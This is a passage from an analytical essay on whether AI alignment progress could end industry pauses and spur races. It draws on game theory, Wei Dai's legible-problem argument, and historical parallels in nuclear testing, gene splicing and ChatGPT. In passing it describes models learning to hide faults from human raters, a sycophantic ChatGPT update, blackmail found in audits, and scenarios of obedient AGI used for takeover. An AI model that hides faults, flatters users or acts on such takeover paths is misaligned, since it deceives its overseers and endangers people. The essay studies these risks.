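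That essay objects that acting alone has often been good. Its examples include Ignaz Semmelweis, the doctor who urged colleagues to wash their hands, and Harriet Tubman, who helped people escape from slavery. Bostrom and colleagues concede that a rule of conformity might have done more harm than good in the past. They also point out that the curse works in reverse when any member of a group can block an action. If all five companies had to agree before restarting, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly doubting a real breakthrough, the chance of an unnecessary pause after such a breakthrough would be 41%.

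Another objection is that societies already have ways to contain the curse. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, describes a chemist who finds a promising malaria drug that may have side effects. The chemist should usually pass it on, because later trials are meant to catch such problems. But Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, badly regulated activities and new technologies, and that future AI belongs to all three groups. The White House Accord leaves the industry to regulate itself, so an AI company has nothing like a drug trial to catch its mistake.

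### Problems that leaders can and cannot see

If every decision-maker overlooks the same problem, more votes and consultation will not reveal it. The AI safety writer Wei Dai based an argument on this possibility in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025). A legible problem is one that company leaders and policymakers can see and understand, such as a chatbot that explains how to make a biological weapon. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot. Leaders are unlikely to deploy a system if they can see a problem with it, but they will not hold it back because of a problem they cannot see.

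Solving legible problems therefore brings deployment forward and leaves less time to solve illegible ones. Suppose researchers need 10 years to solve the last legible problem and 15 to solve an illegible one. Leaders deploy in year 10, and the world is exposed for five years to a danger those leaders do not know about. If extra funding gets the legible problem solved in six years, the exposure lasts nine years. If someone instead persuades leaders that the illegible problem is real, they wait until year 15 and there is no exposure. Dai concludes that work on very legible problems may do more harm than good, and that making an illegible problem legible is almost as valuable as solving it.

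The argument applies even without a race, since a single developer with no rivals could make the same mistake. Dai also applied it to the politics of a pause, and in the comments criticised the Machine Intelligence Research Institute for concentrating on one danger, an AI takeover caused by misalignment. If someone then made an alignment breakthrough, the public and policymakers would see no further reason to hold back, although many illegible problems would remain. This is premise 2 in its strongest form, because campaigners who base the whole case for a pause on one problem make the pause depend on that problem staying unsolved.

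Dai left examples of illegible problems out of the post, reasoning that most readers would dismiss them. Several readers complained, and the omission is a weakness. Nobody can count the problems that leaders have failed to notice, so any estimate of the effect's size is a guess.

The most common objection in the comments was that visible problems don't stop deployment either. One reader recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's company xAI about a week after its chatbot, Grok, called itself "MechaHitler" in July 2025. Another expected competitive pressure to make companies deploy a system even if someone had clearly shown that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. Dai answered that the argument could be restated for whichever problems do delay deployment. But if no problem delays deployment, a safety breakthrough can't speed it up, and premise 1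 fails too.

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra supports Dai on this point. The company could see the model's faults, and fixing them would have let it release the model sooner. Nobody outside the company could have known whether OpenAI would have released a model with a subtler and more dangerous fault.

Other readers accepted that some problems delay deployment but thought that many important ones do not. One argued that Anthropic would be very unlikely to slow down over flaws in the document describing how its models should behave, so improving that document would make the models safer without speeding up their release. The same reader thought that the best time to work on a dangerous problem is often just after it becomes visible, when researchers can reproduce it in experiments and test solutions. A third reply was that research can also delay deployment, for instance by showing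 repeatedly that defences against misuse fail.

Dai discusses another objection, which goes back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. Researchers may have to solve an easy, legible problem, such as aligning today's models, before they can make progress on a harder one. In the example above, suppose work on the legible problem also cut the time needed to solve the hidden one from 15 years to nine. If leaders then deployed in year six, the world would be exposed for three years instead of five, even though deployment came four years earlier.

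One reader worried less about false confidence than about fixes that make hidden problems worse. The reader's main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. People can rate only what they notice, so a model may learn to hide a fault instead of losing it. Such a method would lower the danger leaders perceive and could raise the real danger.

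Dai's argument does not show that solving visible problems is bad overall, because solving one also removes the harm it would have caused. Suppose a visible problem carries a 15% chance of disaster and a hidden one 5%. Even if solving the visible problem leads to earlier deployment that doubles the hidden risk to 10%, the total risk falls from about 19% to 10%. If the visible risk were 5% and the hidden risk 15%, the same doubling would raise the total from about 19% to 30%. But if leaders would never have deployed with the visible problem unsolved, solving it removes no risk, and the earlier deployment only increases the hidden one.

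### When a known method goes unused

Even if everyone agreed that a method worked, developers would still have to apply it. The alignment tax is the extra time and money, or the loss of performance, involved in building an aligned system instead of an unaligned one. Leike warns that knowing how to align a model is not enough, because companies must also actually align the models they build.

A company three months ahead of its only rival might have a system that is ready to deploy but would take six months to align. As in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, the company values winning at 1 and a disaster at 0, and enmity is 0.5, so a safe win for the rival is worth 0.5. An unaligned system has a 20% chance of causing a disaster. If the company deploys at once, its expected value is 0.8. If it stops to align its system, the rival overtakes it, and its expected value is 0.5 if the rival's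 system is safe or 0.4 if the rival has skipped alignment too. The company therefore skips alignment, although it knows how to do it and would rather have an aligned system.

If a better method cuts the work from six months to two, the company can align its system, still finish first and expect a payoff of 1. This is the main reply to the worry about unused methods, since a company has little reason to skip alignment when the alignment tax is small. One reader of *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* gave this as the whole answer to Dai. In that reader's view, leaders already understand the danger and ignore it because the only safe option, not building the technology yet, requires them to give up too much. The reader predicted that leaders "will magically understand alignment overnight" once they have an option that requires a small enough sacrifice.

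A company rarely knows how far ahead it is. Assuming the same payoffs and a rival whose system would be safe, it should take the time to align its system if the chance of being overtaken is below 40%. If ordinary models improved until an unaligned system had only a 5% chance of causing a disaster, that limit would drop to 10%. A partial safety improvement that requires no delay can therefore make a company less willing to take the time to finish aligning its system.

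The alignment tax on current models varies. One researcher did most of the work that ended blackmail in Anthropic's audits, which took a trivial share of the company's staff. Anthropic also delayed its next training run by at least six weeks, partly for the sake of alignment, which was a much larger sacrifice because the leads between companies are so small. No one knows how large the tax would be for a superintelligence. A permanent loss of capability could also be harder to bear than a delay, because it would put a company at a disadvantage for as long as it competed.

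Some experts expect making AI safe to require a lot of work. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who has long warned about AI, thinks that safe AI is possible but that companies would have to make their systems millions of times safer to match the standards for nuclear reactors, Transformer reports. He doesn't expect them to do so without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a safety research group, thinks the world could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7% with international coordination and heavy investment in safety, and that the risk is "very elastic to how much people try". If every developer had to do the same safety work, none would fall behind by doing it. A study described in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* found that firms may support regulation for this reason.

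A high tax also changes how a breakthrough affects a pause. Suppose that in the two-actor game a new method removes all danger, but only a state with no one close behind has time to use it. A state that races alone gets 6, which is better than the 3 from a mutual pause, so the pause is no longer stable. If both race, both skip the method, the danger is still 20%, and each expects −0.4 on average. Holding back while the other races safely is worth 0. Game theorists call this a game of chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. Each state wants to race if the other will hold back, so each has a reason to look as if it will never hold back. If both succeed, they end up in a race that leaves neither of them time to use the method.

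## What followed earlier safety fixes in nuclear testing, gene splicing and chatbots

Nobody has made superintelligence safe, so the argument has not been tested directly. But people have made other technologies less dangerous and kept competing over them, as the mine owners did with the safety lamp. Nuclear tests, gene splicing and chatbots are closer parallels to superintelligence than lamps or cars, because governments or researchers had held back from them or come under pressure to.

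The same four questions apply to each case. Was there restraint, or pressure for it? Was the danger that the fix reduced the reason for that restraint or pressure? Did racing follow? Did harm follow? A case supports the whole argument only if all four answers are yes. The table gives short answers and also covers heritable gene editing, where restraint has lasted despite technical progress.

| Case | Restraint or pressure for it? | Did it rest on the danger that the fix reduced? | Racing afterwards? | Harm afterwards? |
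|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear tests | Yes | Partly | An existing race went on | Far less fallout, but weapons development continued |
| Gene splicing | Yes | Yes | Yes | None of the kind scientists had feared |
| Chatbots | Some caution about releases | Partly | Yes | Some, but no catastrophe |
| Heritable gene editing | Yes | Partly | No general race | One known scandal |

### Nuclear tests go underground

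In 1954 an American bomb test in the Pacific, about 1,000 times as powerful as the Hiroshima explosion, dropped radioactive fallout on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Radiation certainly played a part in one crewman's death, according to Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*. They also cite a 2001 government study, which tentatively concluded that fallout from 1950s tests may have killed more than 11,000 Americans. Alexander Akalovsky, an American official who worked on the test ban negotiations, remembered "big demonstrations, especially in England" and pressure to stop at least atmospheric tests. His account appears in ADST's *Negotiating Limited Test Ban Treaty* (2016), a collection of diplomats' memories.

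The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing in November 1958. Fear of fallout was one reason, but President Eisenhower also cared about his country's image. He had told advisers in 1954 that everybody seemed to think Americans were "skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The moratorium lasted almost three years, until the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, broke it on 1 September 1961, under pressure from his own military and during a crisis over Berlin. The Americans resumed testing about two weeks later. Testing restarted even though no safety fix had made fallout less dangerous, which shows that rivalry can end a pause without a breakthrough.

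The fix was a treaty that the three governments signed on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but allowed them underground, where the earth traps most of the radioactive material, though some still escaped. The counts below come from the Acronym Institute's *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 16 July 1945*, which reproduces Stockholm International Peace Research Institute figures. The atmospheric columns include a few underwater tests.

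| Period | US, atmospheric | US, underground | Soviet, atmospheric | Soviet, underground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1954–58, before the moratorium | 130 | 21 | 75 | 0 |
| 1961–62, after it collapsed | 39 | 67 | 136 | 2 |
| 1964–68, after the treaty | 0 | 229 | 0 | 75 |

The number of American tests rose by half between the two five-year periods, from 151 to 229, while the number of Soviet tests stayed at 75. The comparison understates the increase, because all three governments hurried to finish tests in the autumn of 1958, before the moratorium began. Excluding 1958, the American rate rose from about 19 tests a year to 46, and the Soviet rate from 10 to 15.

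Still, the treaty is better described as letting an existing race continue with much less harm to bystanders than as starting one. Both countries tested far more in 1962 than in any year after the treaty, and the Americans had already moved more than half of their tests underground by then. About two thirds of all American and Soviet test explosions took place after 1963, going by the yearly counts in the Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Testing Tally*.

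Many supporters of the treaty had wanted to ban every test. One explanation for their failure, which closely resembles the argument about AI, is that people stopped caring once the fallout stopped. The encyclopedia entry *Limited Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* reports that public pressure for a full ban fell after 1963 because atmospheric tests had been the most visible sign of the arms race.

The other explanation is that the two sides could not agree on how to check a full ban. Experts from both sides met in Geneva in 1958 and concluded that a network of 170 monitoring posts could detect atmospheric explosions as small as one kiloton. It would catch only 90% of underground explosions down to five kilotons, and a small one might look like an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to send inspectors to suspicious sites. They first asked for about 20 inspections a year, and President Kennedy was eventually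 willing to consider five or six. Khrushchev offered two or three. He later wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

The order of events favours this second explanation, at least for 1963. Negotiators had failed to agree on a full ban while the public was still frightened, before the treaty removed the fallout. America's military chiefs were another obstacle because they wanted to keep testing to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. They accepted the treaty only after the White House met their conditions on future tests.

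The loss of public pressure may explain more about the years that followed. By the end, the two sides were only a few inspections apart, and a frightened public might have pushed them to agree. Multilateral negotiations on a worldwide ban did not begin until 1994. But the Cold War and the dispute over inspections also lasted for decades, so no one can say how much of the delay was due to public indifference. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, by contrast, credits the 1963 treaty with laying the groundwork for the comprehensive ban that countries signed in 1996. That ban has never come into force, although by October 2025 neither the United States nor Russia had tested a nuclear weapon for more than 30 years.

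The nuclear testing case has another weakness as a comparison for AI. Fallout mostly threatened the public, and governments held back because voters and allies objected, whereas Premise 1 is about leaders who fear a disaster that would hit them too.

### Gene splicing and the race for insulin

Gene splicing fits premise 1 much better, because the scientists who did it would have been among the first victims of an accident. They joined DNA from different organisms to make recombinant DNA, and usually put it into bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of the Stanford biochemist Paul Berg, described a plan to splice DNA from a monkey virus and put it into bacteria. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, writes that a worried colleague phoned Berg to talk him out of it, and Berg dropped the experiment. By 1974 other laboratories had made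 splicing much easier. A committee led by Berg then asked scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments. Cobb (2025) writes in *Money and murder* that researchers were "terrified" that they might create new diseases by accident.

Berg and Singer (1995) say in *The recombinant DNA controversy* that scientists universally observed the moratorium. Both had helped organise it and had reason to view it favourably, but Cook-Deegan, who examined breaches of research rules for a government commission, also knew of no violation.

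In February 1975 about 150 people met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to resume the paused gene-splicing experiments. Their main safety idea was to combine bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory with weakened vectors, the DNA molecules that carry a gene into a cell, so that the new genes could not easily spread. In *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) expected such organisms to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude". Laboratories would also match their precautions to the estimated risk, from lab coats and a ban on eating to air locks and compulsory showers. The most dangerous work, such as copying the genes of deadly germs, would still have to wait.

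Participants at the meeting agreed to share the safer bacteria and vectors with any researcher who wanted them, so that lack of access would not force a laboratory to choose between safety and staying competitive. But most of these organisms were still under development, so the scientists were lifting their moratorium partly on the promise of a fix. They insisted that researchers test the weakened strains rigorously before relying on them.

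Stanford had already applied for a patent on gene splicing, and one of the organisers of the Asilomar meeting knew about it. According to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025), he kept quiet because the news would have made the meeting look like a way to get the moratorium lifted so that the inventors could profit.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which pays for much of America's medical research, turned the Asilomar proposals into formal guidelines in June 1976. Donald Fredrickson, its director at the time, later wrote in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* that he could not wait any longer because the voluntary agreements "were losing their hold on the scientists".

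A race to make human insulin in bacteria followed almost at once. Diabetics depended on insulin from animals, and bacteria that made the human kind would be worth a great deal of money. The groups that set out to make it were at Harvard, the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Genentech, a new company with about $100,000 of venture capital. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, warns against seeing this only as a race, since the universities also wanted to train students and answer basic questions about genes.

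The safety fix was only one reason gene splicing advanced so quickly after the moratorium. During the pause, researchers had invented a way of reading DNA about ten times faster than before and built an artificial gene from chemicals. When splicing resumed, they could combine it with both advances. If related techniques improve while one line of work is paused, that work can speed up when it resumes, whatever the reason the pause ended.

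Competition soon strained the rules. In January 1977 the NIH's advisory committee approved a new vector called pBR322, but nobody could use it until the director had also certified it. Axel Ullrich, a young researcher at UCSF, heard about the approval through a chain of phone calls and began using the vector to copy the rat gene for insulin. Cook-Deegan thinks Ullrich did not understand the difference between approval and certification. Ullrich learned on 4 February that the vector was not certified, and by 2 March he had confirmed that he had the gene. On 19 March he destroyed the bacteria. He then repeated the work with a vector that the NIH certified in April, and his laboratory chiefs announced the result in May without mentioning the first attempt. *Science* exposed that attempt in September. *DNA Violations* (The Harvard Crimson, 1977) reported that rivals were by then asking how UCSF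 had worked so fast under strict rules when a Harvard group was taking much longer.

The forbidden vector turned out to be safer than its replacement, so the racers in this breach cut corners without making anything more dangerous. Cook-Deegan contrasts the committee, which met every three months, with laboratories that competed hour by hour. AI evaluators could face a similar mismatch in pace.

Competitors also looked for places where the rules did not apply. Experiments with natural human genes required the highest level of containment, which in the United States existed almost only in military germ-warfare laboratories. Walter Gilbert's Harvard group went to a military research centre in England. Ullrich went to France, where the rules were slightly looser. The winner, Genentech, built its insulin gene from chemicals, which the American guidelines did not cover, and did the work in a leased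 warehouse near San Francisco.

No harm followed after the NIH began easing its gene-splicing guidelines in January 1979. Infectious disease experts had advised that K-12, a weakened laboratory strain of the bacterium *E. coli*, was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982) lists the later steps. In January 1980 the NIH lowered the precautions for many experiments with K-12, the host in about 80% of all studies, and in July 1981 it exempted K-12 experiments from the guidelines. The advisory committee still voted 17 to 3 in February 1982 to keep the remaining rules compulsory for institutions with NIH money.

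In 1995, Berg and Singer wrote that scientists had done millions of experiments without incident, and that the technology had produced hormones, vaccines and other medicines. Lifting the moratorium was the right decision. If anything, the authorities were slow. Fredrickson admitted that within six months the guidelines clearly needed revision, yet the revision took two and a half years. Anyone who uses the insulin race as a warning about AI also has to accept that when a fix works, continued restraint delays benefits and a race can be mostly harmless.

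The gene-splicing case cannot show how a race goes when the fix is only partial. Johnson reports that many people had come to believe the original estimates of risk were exaggerated. If gene splicing was never very dangerous, a badly flawed fix might have looked just as successful as the weakened bacteria did.

Safe laboratories also did nothing to stop people from using the technique as a weapon. In June 1982 the NIH committee considered adding a ban on germ-warfare research to the guidelines but decided that the international convention of 1972 already covered it. The Soviet Union had signed that convention, but in November 1989 Soviet scientists and officers met in Obolensk to discuss a secret plan for genetically modified weapons that could kill millions of Americans, according to Jacobsen (2026), in *Read an excerpt from Annie Jacobsen's Biological War*. The Asilomar fix did not cause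 this programme, which posed a different danger from the accidents that had worried Berg.

### Human feedback and the chatbot race

The chatbot case is the most direct, because the fix, reinforcement learning from human feedback, was alignment research. People choose the better of two answers from a model. A second model learns to predict their choices, and developers train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. Christiano, Leike and colleagues demonstrated the method in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017). They used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which is easy to recognise but hard to define in code.

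The method also made language models much more useful. Before such training, a model asked a question might respond with more questions, because it had only learned to continue text. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) found in *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback* that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of GPT-3, a model more than 100 times its size.

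Developers had kept building language models, but some were cautious about releasing them. In 2016, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after users got it to post racist messages. In November 2022, Meta took down the public version of Galactica, a model for scientists, after three days. Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, by the summer of 2022 but held it back, partly because it did not want to start a race.

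OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Analysts estimated that it had 100 million users two months later. Google's managers declared a "code red", and Microsoft agreed to invest billions of dollars more in OpenAI. In February 2023, Google and Microsoft announced rival chatbots within a day of each other. Microsoft's chatbot soon produced threats against some users and messages urging a journalist to leave his wife, and in response the company limited the length of conversations. Anthropic released Claude in March, the same month that thousands of people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models.

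Training on human feedback had reduced one danger behind the earlier caution, the risk that a chatbot would embarrass its maker with offensive or useless answers. It did not ease Anthropic's worry about a race, and Anthropic gave up its restraint because a rival released a chatbot first.

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the method at OpenAI, defended the work in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (January 2023). He thought it had done little to speed up AI progress, because training models to imitate good examples worked nearly as well and companies would soon have discovered the value of human feedback anyway. He also argued that holding the method back might have led people to underestimate their models, causing a more sudden jump once they noticed. He saw the method as a necessary first step towards techniques for supervising systems that people cannot easily judge, although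 he did not think all research on it was worthwhile.

Critics replied that he was underestimating ChatGPT's effect. Its success had persuaded investors and large companies to put enormous sums into language models, and without human feedback it might have been much less popular. They disagreed with him mainly about what would have happened otherwise. If another company would have released a similar chatbot six months later, the alignment work brought the race forward by six months. If the boom depended on a product as polished as ChatGPT, and imitation could not have produced one, the work had a larger effect.

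Later developments offer some support to each side. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that owed much of its reasoning ability to training on problems whose answers a computer could check. Progress of that kind does not depend on people rating answers, which supports Christiano's view that the race had other causes. On the other side, *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) found that scores on many tests of AI safety rise as models become generally more capable. Some of what companies call safety research may therefore be ordinary product improvement. Wei Dai's 2025 argument about legible problems adds another reason to worry, since rude and useless answers are faults that company leaders can see.

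This safety method has also turned out to be incomplete, and it has failed in a new way. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT, which had hundreds of millions of users, because the update flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had given extra weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings when training it, and people tend to like being agreed with.

This fits the argument only partly. A race clearly followed, but human feedback contributed to it mostly by making the product more valuable (premise 3). There is little sign that it made executives less afraid of losing control, and few of them had been holding back out of that fear in 2022.

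### Heritable gene editing

Restraint has lasted much longer on changing the genes that people pass on to their children. In 1997, Cook-Deegan found that every country with an explicit policy on this restricted it. Germany had made it a crime, Britain did not license it, and the NIH committee would "not at present entertain proposals". Nobody knew how to do it safely at the time anyway.

The technology has since become much better. CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, arrived in 2012, and later versions can change a single letter of the genetic code without cutting through both strands. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited as embryos. Other scientists condemned him instead of rushing to catch up, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

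The position on embryo editing was still restrictive in 2025 and 2026. In May 2025 three large organisations for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium. Since 2015 the American Congress has barred the drug regulator from considering applications, and it renewed the bar in its spending law for the 2026 fiscal year. But there is now some pressure in the other direction. At least two American start-ups announced in 2025 that they would study how to edit embryos safely, and one of them, Preventive, had raised about $30 million.

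Cook-Deegan suggests why this restraint might last longer than the moratorium on gene splicing. Scientists could test for biohazards, and once the results were reassuring, the case for strict rules disappeared. Moral objections to designing children do not go away when the tools improve. Premise 4 of the argument therefore fails in this case, because the restraint depends on something other than fear of an accident.

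The incentives also differ. Parents who want to avoid passing on a disease can often test their embryos and choose a healthy one, so editing offers most of them little extra. No country would fall under a rival's power because the rival edited embryos first. Editing has become safer, but it can still cause unwanted changes that a child would carry for life. So the case shows that restraint can survive a good deal of technical progress when the potential gains are small, but not whether it would survive a complete safety fix or gains as large as those many leaders expect from AI.

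Britain's experience suggests how such a rule can be relaxed without being abandoned. Cook-Deegan had described a proposal to help women with faults in their mitochondria, small structures in the cell that carry a few genes of their own. Doctors would move the nucleus of the mother's egg into a donor's egg with healthy mitochondria. He thought a blanket ban might needlessly stop such couples from having a healthy child. Parliament made an exception for this kind of treatment in 2015, with a licence required for each case, and in July 2025 doctors in Newcastle reported that eight babies had been born through it. Britain's ban on editing embryos for pregnancy stayed in place.

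### How much a few cases can show

These cases are not a random sample. People remember the insulin race and ChatGPT because something dramatic happened, while historians rarely write about safety fixes that led to nothing notable. If racing followed only one fix in ten, 100 fixes would still produce ten examples, enough to fill a persuasive chapter, and readers would never hear about the other 90.

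Each case also happened only once and had several possible causes. It is hard to separate the effect of fallout in 1963 from that of the quarrel over inspections, or the effect of the 1976 guidelines from that of new methods of reading and building DNA. The answers also depend partly on which earlier period is used for comparison. American nuclear testing after the treaty looks faster than in the mid-1950s but slower than in 1962.

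A few cases are more useful for ruling out general claims than for proving them. These show that a race can follow a safety fix and that a ban can last despite technical progress. None clearly shows that a fix made the world more dangerous than it would otherwise have been, which would be the strongest conclusion. Underground testing came closest, if it prolonged the arms race, but it also prevented a great deal of fallout.

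Like drivers, the NIH could learn from experience, because it relaxed its rules in steps over several years. If the first group of weakened bacteria had escaped and made people ill, scientists would probably have had time to stop the experiments. A government that ended a pause on superintelligence because of a flawed safety method might not be able to correct its mistake.

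## Dangers that remain when AI systems obey their operators

The weakened bacteria of the 1970s made laboratory accidents less likely, but they did not stop Soviet officers from planning germ weapons. An alignment method could likewise make accidents less likely without stopping people from misusing AI. According to Premise 5, the new race is dangerous in its own right, which is hardest to defend if alignment works.

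How much a safety method helps depends on who gets it and what they do with it. A careless operator could order an aligned system to help write the code for a more powerful and unsafe one, and a dictator could order it to find dissidents. Alignment may still be a large gain overall, since an uncontrolled superintelligence might do more harm than almost anyone would do with a controlled one. But two of the three dangers that Rendall and colleagues see in a race, that a state loses to its rival and that the race starts a war, could arise even if AI systems obey their operators.

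### From obedient AI to disaster

In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024), Seth Herd, who works on alignment and thinks people can solve it, asks what would happen afterward. He first argues that the owners of the first AGI will want it to take orders, because they like power and prefer their own values to an average of everybody's. Such a system is probably also easier to build than one with good values of its own, and its owners can correct mistakes as they go.

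A model's refusals of harmful requests offer little protection against its owners or anyone who steals it. When one reader objected that the leading companies already sell models that refuse such requests, another answered that anyone who holds a model's files can strip out the refusals without making the model much less capable.

The first owners of AGI could use their lead to attempt a pivotal act, which here means an action that stops anyone else from building AGI. If AI improves fairly slowly, Herd expects the first systems to have no miraculous weapon for this purpose. Their owners would have to hack rival projects to sabotage them, then watch the whole world for new ones. The attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war, and the owners might not dare to try. If they don't stop their rivals, AGI spreads to more and more owners, and the systems become able to design better versions of themselves.

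Finally, one owner tells an AI to hide, build self-replicating factories in a remote place, become more intelligent and attack. Whoever moves first probably wins, so the owners are in a prisoner's dilemma that they play only once. Herd thinks the worst owner will tend to attack first, because decent people hesitate to risk mass destruction. The result could be extinction or a permanent dictatorship.

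As with the unilateralist's curse, the danger grows with the number of owners. Suppose each has a 1% chance per year of giving such an order. With five owners, the chance that somebody gives it within ten years is about 40%. With 100 owners, it is 63% within one year. Nuclear weapons, which Herd considers a fairly similar case, have spread to only nine countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) similarly argues that loss of control could begin when one person releases a capable AI agent without safeguards. Somebody has already told an agent called ChaosGPT to cause harm. It achieved nothing, but a much stronger system that obeyed an order to survive and spread might be impossible to stop.

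A reader pointed out that two of Herd's steps are in tension. If the first attack wins, a pivotal act must be feasible, because an attack that eliminates all rivals is one. If a pivotal act is too hard, an attacker can't stay dominant for long either. Herd replied that a pivotal act can succeed and still be very bloody, so well-meaning owners might put it off until someone worse carried it out.

But the discussion persuaded him that the first owners would see the danger and probably attempt a pivotal act before self-improving systems spread, even if it was risky. He also concluded that the world could survive a handful of superintelligent systems controlled by a few governments, though not indefinitely. He thought no reader had offered a workable solution. His remaining hope was that the first people to talk with a superhuman AI would be alarmed enough to declare a global moratorium. He hoped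 they would share the benefits widely, enforce the ban with as little force as possible, and use their obedient AI to work out how to build one with good values.

In the revised version, the first owner's attempt to stop AI from spreading could cause the disaster. Another reader of Herd's essay doubted that anyone would try, because it would be illegal, the companies had shown no sign of planning it, and the United States had not stopped the Soviet atomic project while it was the only country with the bomb. If that reader is right, AGI spreads, as in the original version.

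Both versions depend on attack having a large advantage over defence. The main objection is that everyone else has AGI too. A lone attacker would start with far fewer resources than the defenders, who could also build self-replicating factories. Herd answered that responsible owners would be slower to turn whole landscapes into military industry, and that it is easier to release a lot of energy than to build something that can withstand it. He admitted that the balance between attack and defence was unknown. Another reader looked for research on the question and found little except an old forum post and a Twitter poll with 30 votes, which attack had won.

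James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks simple countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from a superintelligence. That would make it hard to disarm a large state in a single attack. It would do less to protect a city from a new engineered disease, because the defenders have to stop every attack. If Fearon is right, a sudden conquest of the world is less likely, but Herd's concern about mass destruction largely remains.

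### War to prevent permanent defeat

A state could attack a rival's AI project before it produces superintelligence. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider what might happen if the United States seemed close to a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Nobody knows whether such an advantage is possible, but a rival that feared one might still sabotage or bomb the American project, and might accept some risk of nuclear war to ensure its own survival.

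The United States could promise not to use its AI to destroy other countries, but Patell and Guest give two reasons why the promise would be hard to believe. First, it would have to hold in a future where America is far stronger. A penalty that seems large today, such as losing a trillion dollars, might be trivial to a country whose AI had made it many times richer. Second, intentions change. A new president might have different aims, and the president who made the promise might become more aggressive once domination was possible. Alignment doesn't solve either problem, because an obedient AI does whatever its owner wants at the time.

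A private company's breakthrough could cause the same fear. The company DeepMind built AlphaGo, a program that beat the best human players of the board game Go. According to research that Patell and Guest quote, Chinese military researchers treated DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

Better alignment can also remove a reason for war. Suppose a lagging state sees a 20% chance that the leader's project will escape control and, if it doesn't, a 25% chance that the leader will destroy the lagging state. Waiting then carries a 40% chance of disaster, so if a strike on the project has a 30% chance of ending equally badly, the lagging state does better to strike. Perfect alignment lowers the danger of waiting to 25%, which makes waiting the better choice. But if the leader had paused the project before the breakthrough, there was no project to attack, and restarting it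 creates a 25% danger where there was none.

Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt that a preventive war would happen. Politicians who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction would have no reason to fight over it. A strike might not destroy the rival's programme. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power over research that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a visible explosion in AI capability might seem just as threatening. A crisis over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, would be especially dangerous during a race.

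War could also start without a deliberate decision to stop a rival. AI is harder for governments to measure than missiles and aircraft, so each side might overrate its chances of winning. One side might also enter a crisis without knowing that the other had already broken into its computers. A state that thought it was falling behind might let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for this. Even a perfectly aligned launch system would start a war if it followed its instructions after a false alarm.

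Uncertainty can lower the risk of an attack as well as raise it. Patell and Guest point out that a rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will get one, or that America would use it to destroy anyone. The rival may also expect to catch up later. Modest reassurance could then be enough to prevent an attack, without requiring the rival to trust America forever.

### Seizing power without human help

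Even dictators need soldiers who are willing to shoot, and police and officials who turn up for work. Kulveit and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gradual Disempowerment* that if a government antagonises its security forces too much, they can overthrow it or stand aside while others do. The population can also protest or revolt as a last resort. Obedient AI could weaken both checks by doing the work of soldiers and informers, and by predicting unrest early enough for the government to suppress it.

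Plotters who want to seize power with an AI army need it to be aligned, because it must obey them. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) describe a dilemma in which misaligned AGI might take power from humanity, while aligned AGI might let a few humans do so. They think many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle other techniques need not. They recommend combining alignment with better governance and with methods for controlling AI systems and making them harder to manipulate.

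A rise in misuse would have to be large to cancel the benefit of alignment. Suppose a race carries a 20% chance of losing control and a separate 5% chance of catastrophic misuse, for a total risk of 24%. If a breakthrough cuts the chance of losing control to 1%, the total risk falls unless the chance of misuse rises above about 23%. But if the two sides had been pausing before the breakthrough, and the pause had kept both risks near zero, a race would leave the world worse off even if the chance of misuse stayed at 5%.

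The danger also depends on whom the AI obeys. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, AI researcher David Krueger says that power becomes extremely concentrated if AI obeys its developers. He says the result may look a little like anarchy if it instead obeys whoever is using it, though society might adapt if the change came smoothly. Widening access to prevent a coup would therefore bring back Herd's problem of too many owners.

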